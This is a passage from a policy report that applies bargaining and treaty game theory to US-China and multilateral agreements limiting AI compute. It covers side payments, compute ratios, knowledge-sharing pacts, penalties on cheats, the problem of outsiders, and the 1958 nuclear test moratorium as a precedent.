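| Unequal cuts with payment | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 to the low-cost state | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Ideal cuts (δ of at least 0.5) | 0.625 | 2.50 | 0.94 to the low-cost state | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.56 |

Which state pays depends on how they divide the cuts. If both have to make the same cut, the low-cost state pays the high-cost state to agree to a deeper one. If the low-cost state makes most of the cuts, it receives the payment.

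The table also shows why states might not choose the arrangement with the largest joint gain. When δ is 0.4, the low-cost state gets 0.30 from the best deal with payments and 0.45 from equal cuts without them. The high-cost state can't make up the difference with a larger yearly payment, because it would then rather cheat than pay.

The example also assumes that the low-cost state has enough compute to cut. If idle chips make the United States the high-cost state, the efficient bargain would have China cut more and the United States pay for it. But China has about a seventh as much compute, and in Gan's simulated race most of the danger comes from the leader. Under a long freeze, China might instead be the high-cost state. The United States would then do most of the holding back, and China would compensate it, perhaps by guaranteeing supplies of rare earths.

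### Depth and membership

Giving states different obligations can also let an agreement include reluctant states without becoming shallower. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that agreements that start with a few committed members tend to become deeper than those that admit everybody at once. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) traced that conclusion to an assumption that all members must adopt the same policy, which means that admitting a reluctant state pulls everyone's obligation towards what it will accept. When obligations can differ, the reluctant state can make a small cut while the others make large ones.

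In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a pollution limit for each member, and the treaty starts only if every invited state accepts. The proposer has to offer each state enough to make it sign and then comply. If a member cheats, the others return to their old pollution levels for a set number of periods. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2.

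| Members | Proposer's emissions | Emissions of each of the three other committed states | Reluctant state's emissions | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The four committed states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Admitting the fifth state leads the three other committed states to cut more in exchange for its reduction. The fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. It would be better off staying outside the treaty and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own, but under the unanimity rule there is no treaty unless it signs. Gilligan acknowledges that real treaties seldom require every relevant state to ratify.

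The evidence from trade is mixed. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears when a group first negotiates an agreement, because a large group wants more varied things, but not in its follow-up agreements. Tailored terms also take more work. Thompson and Verdier describe in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* a choice between offering every state the same inducements, which wastes some on states that would have complied for less, and negotiating many separate deals.

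Gilligan's result carries over to AI only where one state's restraint can make up for another's lack of it. Pollution adds up, so a tonne less from one country offsets a tonne more from another. The danger from AI may not add up like this. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it depends only on the more capable player. If so, a follower that stopped completely would not make the world any safer while the leader kept going. If one state could train models a hundred times larger than the other, everyone would face the risk from the larger models.

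Unequal terms are therefore better suited to total compute, inspection duties and money than to the capability ceiling. When capability has to be unequal for a time, the leader can bear the burden, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where the leader waits for the follower.

### Ratios, chips and access to models

The most direct way to set unequal terms is to agree on a ratio between the two states' compute. With the earlier starting point of 70 units for the leader and 10 for the follower, a freeze would keep the ratio at seven to one. If the leader stayed at 70 and the follower could add 2 units a year, the ratio would fall to five to one after two years and three and a half to one after five. The leader would not have to switch off any more chips than under a freeze. It would compensate the follower by letting it narrow the gap, which the follower might value more than money.

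A state could also compensate others with the technology itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests distributing AI resources and technologies to attract states behind the frontier, and cites work by Dennis and others suggesting that this might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A leader that sells its models to members of an agreement earns revenue while compensating them. The paper also proposes penalizing uncertified states by having certified members restrict trade in AI products with them.

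Aarne and Petrie describe a way for the leader to share a model by loading it onto secured chips in the follower's own data centres. The follower could use the model privately but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. The leader might charge a market price. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the chips alone could enforce a duty to share, because somebody would have to hold the model in trust until the leader handed it over, so they expect states to rely on ordinary pressure to enforce that duty.

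The forms of payment differ in how easily the payer can stop them after a breach and in how much they would help the recipient race to develop AI.

| Form of payment | Can the payer stop after a breach? | Would it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|
| Money or lower tariffs | Yes, from the next payment | Only if the recipient can buy chips with the proceeds |
| Exported chips | Only future deliveries | Yes, directly |
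| Rented computing in the payer's data centres | Yes, at once | Little, if the payer monitors its use |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Somewhat, through distillation and help with research |
| A model on secured chips in the recipient's data centres | No | Somewhat |
| Older research results | Only future results | Yes |

In the two-state example, the payer must be able to withhold the payment each year, which favours money, tariffs and rented services. But the leader could then also stop the payment without cause, and China would have reason to discount such a promise after years of changing American export rules.

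### Sharing knowledge in return for abstention

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when a leader would keep such a promise. In the model, two states do research that yields discoveries at random. Each discovery brings a continuing benefit, which a state keeps to itself until its rival gains the same knowledge, after which the two split it. Research is costly and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The state that makes it gains in every later period, and the other state loses.

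Under their pact, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower does any research or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research or suffering its own accidents. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and keeps that final discovery to itself.

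Whether the pact holds depends on how far behind the follower is. In one numerical example, a state has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period of research, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Losing the race is four times as bad as winning it is good. If the follower is one discovery behind, its chance of winning is high enough that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. Both keep the pact only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

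Lower stakes make the pact harder to keep. If losing becomes only a quarter as harmful, the follower becomes willing to abstain whatever the gap between the two states, but the leader no longer minds a race and won't share at any gap.

Whether the pact can work also depends on the value of ordinary AI progress. If that value is low, a follower that is far enough behind gives up or accepts the pact. If it is moderate, the pact can work only when the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large, as in the example. If it is very high, no gap prevents a race. The rapid growth of AI revenue in 2026 suggests that a very high value is at least possible.

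#### Why money can fail where knowledge works

In an extension of the model, the leader pays the follower in wealth and keeps its discoveries to itself, so the gap widens with every discovery. Eventually the follower is so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped, so the leader would stop them. The follower foresees this and would start racing shortly before that point. The leader foresees that and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the deal fails from the start.

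This happens mainly when discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. In other cases, a deal to pay money works even though a deal to share knowledge would fail. The advantage of sharing knowledge is that it keeps the follower close enough to race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

The yearly payment of 0.6 in the two-state example avoids this problem only because the effects of restraint do not accumulate, so the high-cost state needs its rival's restraint as much in the tenth year as in the first. If restraint steadily weakened the low-cost state, the high-cost state would eventually do better to stop paying.

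Stafford and Trager also find that the pact can hold despite some secrecy. In one version of their model, the follower can research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It sometimes gains nothing by doing so, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely. In a separate version, the follower can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one result on a fixed schedule. The pact can hold here too, for some parameter values, although an honest leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing to share.

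#### How well the pact fits the United States and China

Under the pact, the leader still builds transformative AI at its own pace. The pact would reduce the danger only by preventing accidents by the follower and removing some of the pressure to hurry. Someone who thinks the leader's programme is the main risk would see little benefit in it.

China would also have to give up the race, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. American companies have less to sell than the model assumes, because Chinese developers already learn a lot for free from published research and distillation. The United States would have to stop much of that flow before it could offer the same knowledge as a reward.

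### Concessions to a leader that expects to win

Payments might also have to go to the leader. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that is so far ahead that it would rather race than sign, and suggest that the follower could offer it better terms. Their model gives each state 1 from an equal agreement and 0 if it loses the race or a catastrophe occurs. Racing is worth

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning.

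Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. If a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and the leader expects to win 80% of the time otherwise, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the equal agreement, and only 0.27 to the follower. If the follower gave up 0.2 to the leader, the agreement would be worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower, and both would prefer it to racing.

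By this reasoning, two states can reach a deal even if one is much more likely to win the race. Their chances of winning add up to 100%, so racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 to them together, whatever the odds. An equal agreement is worth 2 in total. As long as the agreement is worth more in total than racing and the states can transfer value freely, some concession will satisfy both, and the odds determine only which state makes it. If winning were worth 2.5, racing would be worth 2.25 in total, and no concession would satisfy both.

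Governments can't transfer value that freely, but China could accept a less favourable compute ratio, more intrusive inspection of its sites than of American ones, or worse terms of trade. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe that destroys both. If losing is worth more than nothing, the total value of racing is higher, which leaves less room for a deal.

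The terms on which states join also affect later compliance. A follower that concedes compute is weaker afterwards, so its threat to resume racing is less effective, and the leader may demand further concessions. Concessions in money or trade would avoid this problem.

### Strengthening a future cheat

Paying the follower in chips to keep it in the agreement could make the agreement impossible to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up so fast that the two states would not pay to deter it at the baseline cost of monitoring.

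Sharing knowledge has a similar effect. Stafford and Trager's pact works because the follower stays close enough to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. But a close follower also needs less time to catch up after a secret restart, so the leader has less time to respond. A large transfer of technology would therefore require better inspection.

Civilian nuclear technology raises the same difficulty. Stafford and Trager treat the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain of this kind, in which states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with nuclear energy. They cite studies that found states were more likely to pursue weapons after receiving such help, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

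The safest payments under an AI agreement are probably those that help the recipient's economy but are of little use in an AI race, such as medicines, lower tariffs or finished AI services that run in the payer's data centres. Money would also be fairly safe if inspectors tracked every new chip. Without that tracking, the recipient could spend it on smuggled chips for a secret cluster.

### Overstated costs

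If an agreement gives more to states with high costs, states will claim to have high costs. In the two-state example, suppose the low-cost state pretends that its cost is 1.6 instead of 0.4. The best agreement between two states with costs of 1.6 is an equal cut of 0.5 with no payment. The low-cost state gains 0.45 under that agreement, but only 0.30 if it tells the truth and accepts the agreement with a payment. Its lie halves the joint gain, from 1.50 to 0.75.

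The high-cost state is less tempted to overstate its cost. If it claimed a cost of 3.2 instead of 1.6, it would have to cut by only 0.25 but would pay 0.7 instead of 0.6. Its yearly gain would rise from 1.20 to 1.25.

Negotiators can reduce the loss by offering a choice of two deals. In the first, both states cut by 0.5 and there is no payment. In the second, the low-cost state cuts by 1.56 and receives a payment of 0.31, while its partner cuts by 0.625. A state with a cost of 0.4 gets 0.45 from either deal, so it gains nothing by lying, and a slightly larger payment would make it prefer the second. A state with a cost of 1.6 would choose the first because it would lose heavily under the second. When the low-cost state takes the deeper cut, the joint gain is 1.39, so inducing honesty reduces the joint gain by only 0.11 instead of 0.75.

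Inspectors could check some claims about cost, since they could estimate the expense of an idle data centre and listed companies publish their revenue. They could not check how much a government values its position against a rival or how much it fears what inspectors might learn, and these concerns may outweigh the financial ones. Complaints from companies would be unreliable evidence, because both governments could arrange them.

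### Ratios as rank

A published compute ratio shows which state is ahead. The naval treaties between the world wars, which limited battleships by ratio, caused resentment in Japan for this reason. A Chinese government might prefer a worse deal without a published ratio to a better one that limited China's compute to one-seventh of the American level.

Compensation can overcome some objections of this kind. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many states without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the states that had them. According to Stafford and Trager, they accepted the treaty only after the drafters added guarantees on peaceful nuclear technology. But those states were mostly not rivals of the superpowers, and several had a superpower's promise of protection. Neither of these reasons to accept a lesser position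 applies to China.

American export controls have already tested something close to a fixed, unequal quota. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that the controls failed partly because they required China to accept American dominance indefinitely, and Beijing chose self-sufficiency instead. A concession has to be small enough for the other side to accept. A ratio that narrows on a published schedule would require a smaller concession than a fixed one, and so would a common rule with unequal results, such as the same ceiling on training runs for both sides.

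An American president who paid China to comply would be accused of funding a rival. Payments to poorer countries are easier to defend, such as those from the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps them phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Why patient states may bargain harder

In the two-state example, more patient states can sustain deeper cuts, but they also have a wider range of payments to negotiate over. At a δ of 0.4, a payment of exactly 0.6 supports cuts of 0.5 and 2.0. At a δ of 0.76, any payment between 0.78 and 1.59 supports the ideal cuts, and the low-cost state gains between 0.15 and 0.96 a year, depending on the payment they agree on.

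Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows how this can delay agreement. In the model, two states first choose between two deals, one favouring each state, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If states care a great deal about the future, they can enforce either deal, but each also gains more in total from the deal it prefers and minds a year's delay less, so it has more reason to hold out.

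In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 1 more per year than the worse one, and each state loses 5 for every year without an agreement. In the slowest equilibrium, the states have a 63% chance of settling within a year if they discount the future at 10% a year. At 5%, the chance falls to 39% and the average delay doubles from one year to two.

When states can't observe each other's losses from having no agreement, a state can signal that its own losses are low by holding out. Suppose each state knows its own yearly loss, which is between 1 and 2, but not its rival's. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years and a state that loses 1.1 for about 17, unless its rival gives in first. Only a state with fairly low losses would wait that long, so waiting is more convincing than any statement about those losses. By the same logic, a government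 that believes it is winning the AI race can demand better terms.

However, very one-sided terms are harder to enforce. Suppose a state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other side responds, each state loses 1 a year without an agreement, and both have the same discount rate. Under Fearon's condition, an even split of a yearly benefit of 1 can then withstand a detection lag about 60% longer than a 90–10 split can, because the state with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. A leader that uses its strength to win most of the benefit would therefore need faster inspections to keep it.

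Fearon's model allows only two deals, which exaggerates the deadlock. Standard theory predicts immediate agreement when bargainers can propose any division of the benefit and know each other's costs. If they don't know each other's costs, long standoffs remain possible even when they can propose any division.

His argument also explains why negotiators seem to worry more about shares than about cheating. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously over it. If American and Chinese officials began arguing about compute ratios and payments, that would suggest both thought they could enforce a deal.

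Delay does an unusual kind of harm in AI negotiations, because the states keep racing while they argue. Fearon finds that standoffs are shorter when each year without agreement does more harm relative to what the states are disputing. Governments that feared a race would therefore settle sooner. He also finds that states agree faster when the benefits will last for only a limited time. Short agreements that reopen the quotas at each renewal would lower the stakes of the first negotiation, but states would have to argue over the quotas again every few years.

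## Agreements with more than two states

A state that punishes a cheat by returning to racing harms itself as well as the cheat, and in an agreement with more than two states it also harms every other member that complied. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on sustaining cooperation, describes the standard model of this problem, a public goods game. Each of n players contributes one unit or nothing, a factor λ multiplies the total, and all n players share the result equally.

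With eight states and a λ of 4, a state gives up 1 for each contribution it makes, and every state, including the contributor, gains 0.5. If all contribute, each gets 3 a year. If one stops, it gets 3.5 and the other seven get 2.5 each. If those seven stop too, every state gets 0. Each of the seven has then given up 2.5 a year to punish a breach that reduced its payoff by 0.5.

Suppose only two of the seven stop contributing. The cheat still benefits from the other five's contributions, so it gets 2.5 a year, slightly less than the 3 it got by complying. This deters a state only if its δ is at least 0.5, compared with 0.14 if all seven stop. The two punishers also get 2.5, but the five that keep contributing get only 1.5, so the punishment hurts them more than it hurts the cheat.

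### Why treaties among many states stay small

States can also avoid an obligation by never signing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no outside authority can enforce and found that they do little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource.

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example of his model. Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each gains 10 for every unit of pollution that any of them cuts, and a cut of q units costs the country making it 0.125q². A country outside the agreement considers only its own benefit and cuts 40 units. Members choose what is best for them as a group, so each cuts 40 units multiplied by the number of members.

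| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

The treaty stops growing at three members. A country that leaves a group of four saves 3,000 by making smaller cuts. The other three then have one fewer country's benefits to consider, so they cut by 120 each instead of 160. The total cut, including the departing country's, falls by 240 units. The departing country loses 2,400 in benefits as a result, so it gains 600 overall by leaving. In a group of three, the saving and the loss are both 1,600, so no member gains by leaving. A three-member treaty raises the ten countries' combined payoff from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves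 about 12% of the possible gain.

Members punish a country for leaving only to the extent that doing so is in their own interest, which makes the punishment credible but weak. Other assumptions about costs and benefits produce treaties that anywhere from no countries to all countries join. But the FAO chapter explains that a treaty attracts many countries only when full cooperation would add little to what they would do anyway.

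Repeated interaction does less to sustain cooperation among three or more states than between two. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that if three or more states can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that achieves full cooperation, however patient they are. All of them may still sign a treaty, but only because it requires too little of each.

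Barrett also argues that a treaty able to stop members from leaving needs no further measures to stop them from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like a non-member. This doesn't carry over to AI if secrecy gives a state an advantage, because a state with no wish to leave openly might still gain from a secret breakout.

The result on small treaties is less discouraging for AI than for pollution. Three of ten identical countries cause 30% of the pollution, whereas two countries have received about 82% of the AI compute shipped since 2022. A small AI agreement could therefore restrain most of the activity that matters, as long as other states did not expand their own activity to offset the restraint.

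### Penalties that fall on the cheat

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, offer a more hopeful answer for large groups. Under their rule, called linear compensation, a state that falls short one year has to do more the next, and the others do correspondingly less:

new obligation = target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

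Suppose five states each promise to cut 10 units and one cuts only 5. Its shortfall is 5 and the average shortfall is 1. With α at 1.5, that state must cut 16 units the next year while the other four cut 8.5 each, so the total stays at 50. If the state that fell short complies, all five return to cutting 10 units each the year after.

The four honest states gain from this penalty, so the cheat can't persuade them to overlook the breach. If all states benefit equally from the cuts, an α above 1/δ (1.32 when δ is 0.76) is enough to make falling short unprofitable. Heitzig and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no group of members can gain by breaking the rule together.

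If the cheat ignored the penalty and cut only 5 units again, its next obligation would be 23.2 and the others' would fall to 6.7 each. The response therefore moves towards unrestrained competition gradually, and only while the cheat persists. Adding the shortfall to the cheat's future obligation without reducing anyone else's would be a weaker response. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did this, multiplying shortfalls by 1.3. A country that never made up its shortfall would have escaped punishment.

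The proof assumes that all states can see each other's contributions after every period, and that one more unit of restraint costs every state the same. A market in emission permits equalizes this cost for pollution. A market in compute quotas might do the same for AI, but a state that sold its quota would be helping its rival to race. The proof also sets no upper limit on what a state may have to contribute, so the required cut could exceed the compute a state has, as when a state with 20 units would have to cut 23.2.

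In this model, as in Gilligan's model of pollution, only the total cut matters, so it fits AI poorly if the danger depends on the most capable AI system. Linear compensation would suit visible, moderate breaches of a compute quota, such as opening a data centre early, but it would do little against a secret attempt to win the AI race outright.

### What other states could lose, and what they could do

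An AI agreement would need different things from different countries.

| Kind of state | Examples | What restraint would cost it | How it could undermine the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | United States, China | Revenue, idle compute and position | Break out, or move research to a non-member |
| Suppliers of chips and chipmaking tools | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Sales, and returns on new factories | Supply non-members, or let chips go unrecorded |
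| Hosts of large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Rental income and plans to become an AI hub | Rent chips to developers avoiding the limits |
| States with little compute | Most others | Better AI services, and a chance to catch up later | Shelter hidden sites or researchers |

The suppliers' losses depend heavily on the kind of limit. A ceiling on training runs would let them go on selling chips, while a freeze on installed compute would leave them selling mostly replacements for worn-out chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that nobody could accumulate enough for a quick breakout. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the cost of such a cap but would have no vote on it, because the council's only initial members would be the United States and China.

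Countries that supply AI hardware could demand a good deal in return for joining. The Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, so either country could leave a large gap in the controls by refusing to join. Taiwan also presents a diplomatic problem because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

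Some countries have their own AI developers not far behind the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there. In July 2026, both companies were below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law on frontier AI. The ban in the MIRI draft starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of that, so it could apply even to companies well behind the frontier.

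States with little compute have the least to give up, but joining would still cost them money. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. The team also worries that researchers will move to these countries. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of emigrants could greatly strengthen a programme abroad. The draft would therefore forbid members' citizens from helping with banned research anywhere, and the team wants to fund safer jobs for people who leave the field.

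### Making it costly to stay outside

In the pollution example, the fourth country would lose 600 by joining and the tenth would lose 12,600. Staying out becomes more tempting as the treaty grows, because an outsider benefits from the other countries' cuts. Members of an AI treaty could withhold chips from outsiders, though not the safety that their restraint produces. If access to chips were worth more than 12,600 to each country and only members had it, all ten would stay in.

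A penalty of this kind can also make the treaty grow. Barrett notes that when members restrict trade with non-members, each state wants to join if enough others have joined. The first members of an AI agreement should therefore include the states that supply chips. A state outside the agreement would then have almost nowhere to buy chips, and those it already had would wear out or become obsolete.

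Suppliers also lose sales when they withhold chips, so outsiders might doubt that they would keep withholding them. Barrett finds trade restrictions most believable when members of an agreement fear that the restricted activity will move abroad, as members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did. Members of an AI agreement would have a similar fear, since a chip sold to an outsider could help it overtake them.

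Export controls like those the United States applies to China slow the target, but they give it no reason to restrain its AI development if it faces the same restrictions whatever it does.

**Membership terms in the MIRI draft.** The draft normally lets members, but not non-members, buy AI chips from members. Trade in chipmaking equipment, even between members, needs the Executive Council's unanimous approval. As a member, China would have much freer access to foreign chips than it has now, but the United States could still veto its purchase of lithography machines. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines than about chips because chips last only a few years, while a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

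Non-members could still rent chips located in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The draft would also allow this access to be ended. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add technical help for poorer members and a ban on importing AI services from non-members, since these services might undercut companies that obey the rules. Supervised access is the gentler measure and probably the better one for a country that wants AI for its hospitals and businesses, but it does little for a government that wants its own frontier programme.

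*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a **Secure Chips Agreement** with a smaller group of founders. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that countries apply them, and only countries that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. A country that failed could qualify later by changing its rules. The agreement needs the active support of only five producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

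It would start with a registry of advanced chips, which could be built from the reports of six companies. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips. The five would refuse to supply countries outside the system only in the last phase. Belfield argues that the producers would have their own reasons to refuse, because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their security and their companies.

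Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first. This makes the scheme easier to start than the MIRI draft, but it also leaves China free to supply Huawei's chips to others outside the agency. That matters little while Huawei makes so few chips and China itself is short of them, but it could matter a great deal in the 2030s. The MIRI draft would prevent this by bringing China in, but it would also give China a veto over the whole system.

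Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement would divide states into two classes. Belfield thinks large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this. They would have a stronger complaint if the five producers kept racing, so the scheme would be easier to defend as a supplement to a US-China agreement than as a substitute for one.

**Force.** If denial and sanctions failed, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb a project that threatened to produce superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but non-members would not be bound by that promise. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. These terms might keep a small state in the agreement, but they are hardly enforceable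 against the United States or China.

Each member would rather leave the policing of outsiders to others, but a few willing members may be enough. *Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment* (Johnson, 2015) shows that a few punishers can move a whole population of defectors to cooperation if they choose their targets well. A sanction too weak to move ten outsiders at once might be enough for one at a time, and the United States and China could impose it without waiting for the other members.

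### A core of two while others catch up

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Other countries have received about 18% of the compute shipped since 2022, nearly twice China's share. But that compute is spread over many countries, and American companies own part of it, so no other country is close to China's position.

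Gan's agreement game gives a rough idea of how much an outsider would matter to the two states. If an outsider has a probability x of taking control of the technology while both hold back, and each state then gets the 0.6 that a waiting state gets, restraint is worth 2.5 − 1.9x to each. The other payoffs stay the same, assuming either state could stay ahead of the outsider by racing. The table applies Gan's formulas at the baseline cost of monitoring.

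| Chance that an outsider takes control | Response window needed (months) | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 8.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| 15% | 13.2 | Never |

An outsider with only a 15% chance of winning is therefore enough to prevent an agreement, even though mutual restraint is still worth more than twice as much as mutual racing. The outsider makes cheating relatively more attractive and reduces how much the two states will spend on catching each other cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until about month 20, even with the outsider's chance at 15%. Keeping chips away from outsiders would also help, by lowering x.

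In practice, an outsider's chance of overtaking the members would start low and rise during the pause. Finke thinks a realistic chance of this might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, one of the few grounds on which the law of treaties lets a state leave even if the agreement has no withdrawal clause.

If the country catching up were an American ally, the United States might tolerate its programme while China suspected that it was an American project moved abroad. The suspicion would be reasonable, since the MIRI Technical Governance Team lists secret work with non-members among the ways a member could cheat. China might then resume racing even if the United States had no part in the programme. An agreement would need to specify whether members are responsible for their allies' research and for chips their companies own overseas.

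The United States and China could also respond by raising their ceiling together, just far enough to stay ahead of the fastest outsider. That would preserve their inspections and avoid a race between them, but the outsider's progress would then determine how much restraint was left.

Deeper cuts by the two leading states would let more countries outside the agreement rival them. If the United States and China each cut to the equivalent of China's present share, 10% of the compute shipped since 2022, other countries would together hold almost as much as the two combined. Lower ceilings on training runs would likewise put more countries in a position to exceed them. A small cluster could pass the MIRI draft's limit within weeks, so a halt at that level needs controls over almost every country. Only an outsider with an enormous data centre could soon pass 10²⁷ FLOP, so the two leading states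 could maintain that limit for longer with only the chip suppliers' help.

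## What past agreements show

States have agreed to limit nuclear tests, battleships, oil production and ozone-destroying chemicals without a higher authority to enforce the limits. These agreements provide some evidence on whether the threat of returning to competition deters cheating, and on how unequal costs affect an agreement. The five cases here were chosen for their relevance, so they cannot show how often such agreements succeed, especially since governments gave up on many others before signing anything.

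### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Fear of fallout was spreading when the Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. That August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did not resume testing. The arrangement had no treaty or inspectors, so it depended on little besides the threat to start testing again.

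The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing survived a breach in its first week. American laboratories had rushed through 29 tests in October, and the Soviet Union fired two more on November 1 and 3, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower (1958) protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* but did not resume American tests, and the Soviet Union then stopped. Under a grim trigger strategy, in which any breach ends cooperation permanently, the moratorium would have ended there. Because the United States forgave the two late tests, both sides refrained from testing for almost three years.

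The suspension formally expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower said the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any tests in advance.

On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. The largest, at 50 megatons or more, remains the biggest bomb any country has exploded. In the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official American history, John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes that the series showed every sign of careful preparation.

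On September 5, President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first, a small one in Nevada, followed ten days later. Because the United States had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, it did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, more than five months after the Soviet atmospheric series ended. Together, the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

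The moratorium on testing had held back the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Soviet stockpile was roughly a tenth the size of the American one and had more catching up to do. With that lead, Kennedy could express himself "entirely confident" in the size of the American stockpile in the *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961).

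Inspection would also have hurt the Soviet Union more, and disagreement over it blocked a permanent ban. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter later told colleagues that the scientists had based this judgement largely on a single underground explosion. New American data then suggested, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Washington at first wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Moscow would accept no more than three. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".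 Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear in their security requirement.

The threat of American tests did not deter the Soviet Union in 1961, but by then the threat was probably weak. The Pentagon had pressed for tests throughout the moratorium. The Office of the Historian's *August 1961*, a list of declassified papers, includes an August 23 memorandum about a possible presidential announcement that testing would resume. If the Soviet government expected American tests soon anyway, it had little to lose by testing first. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his military during a crisis over Berlin, and he objected to the tests that France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had carried out since 1960.

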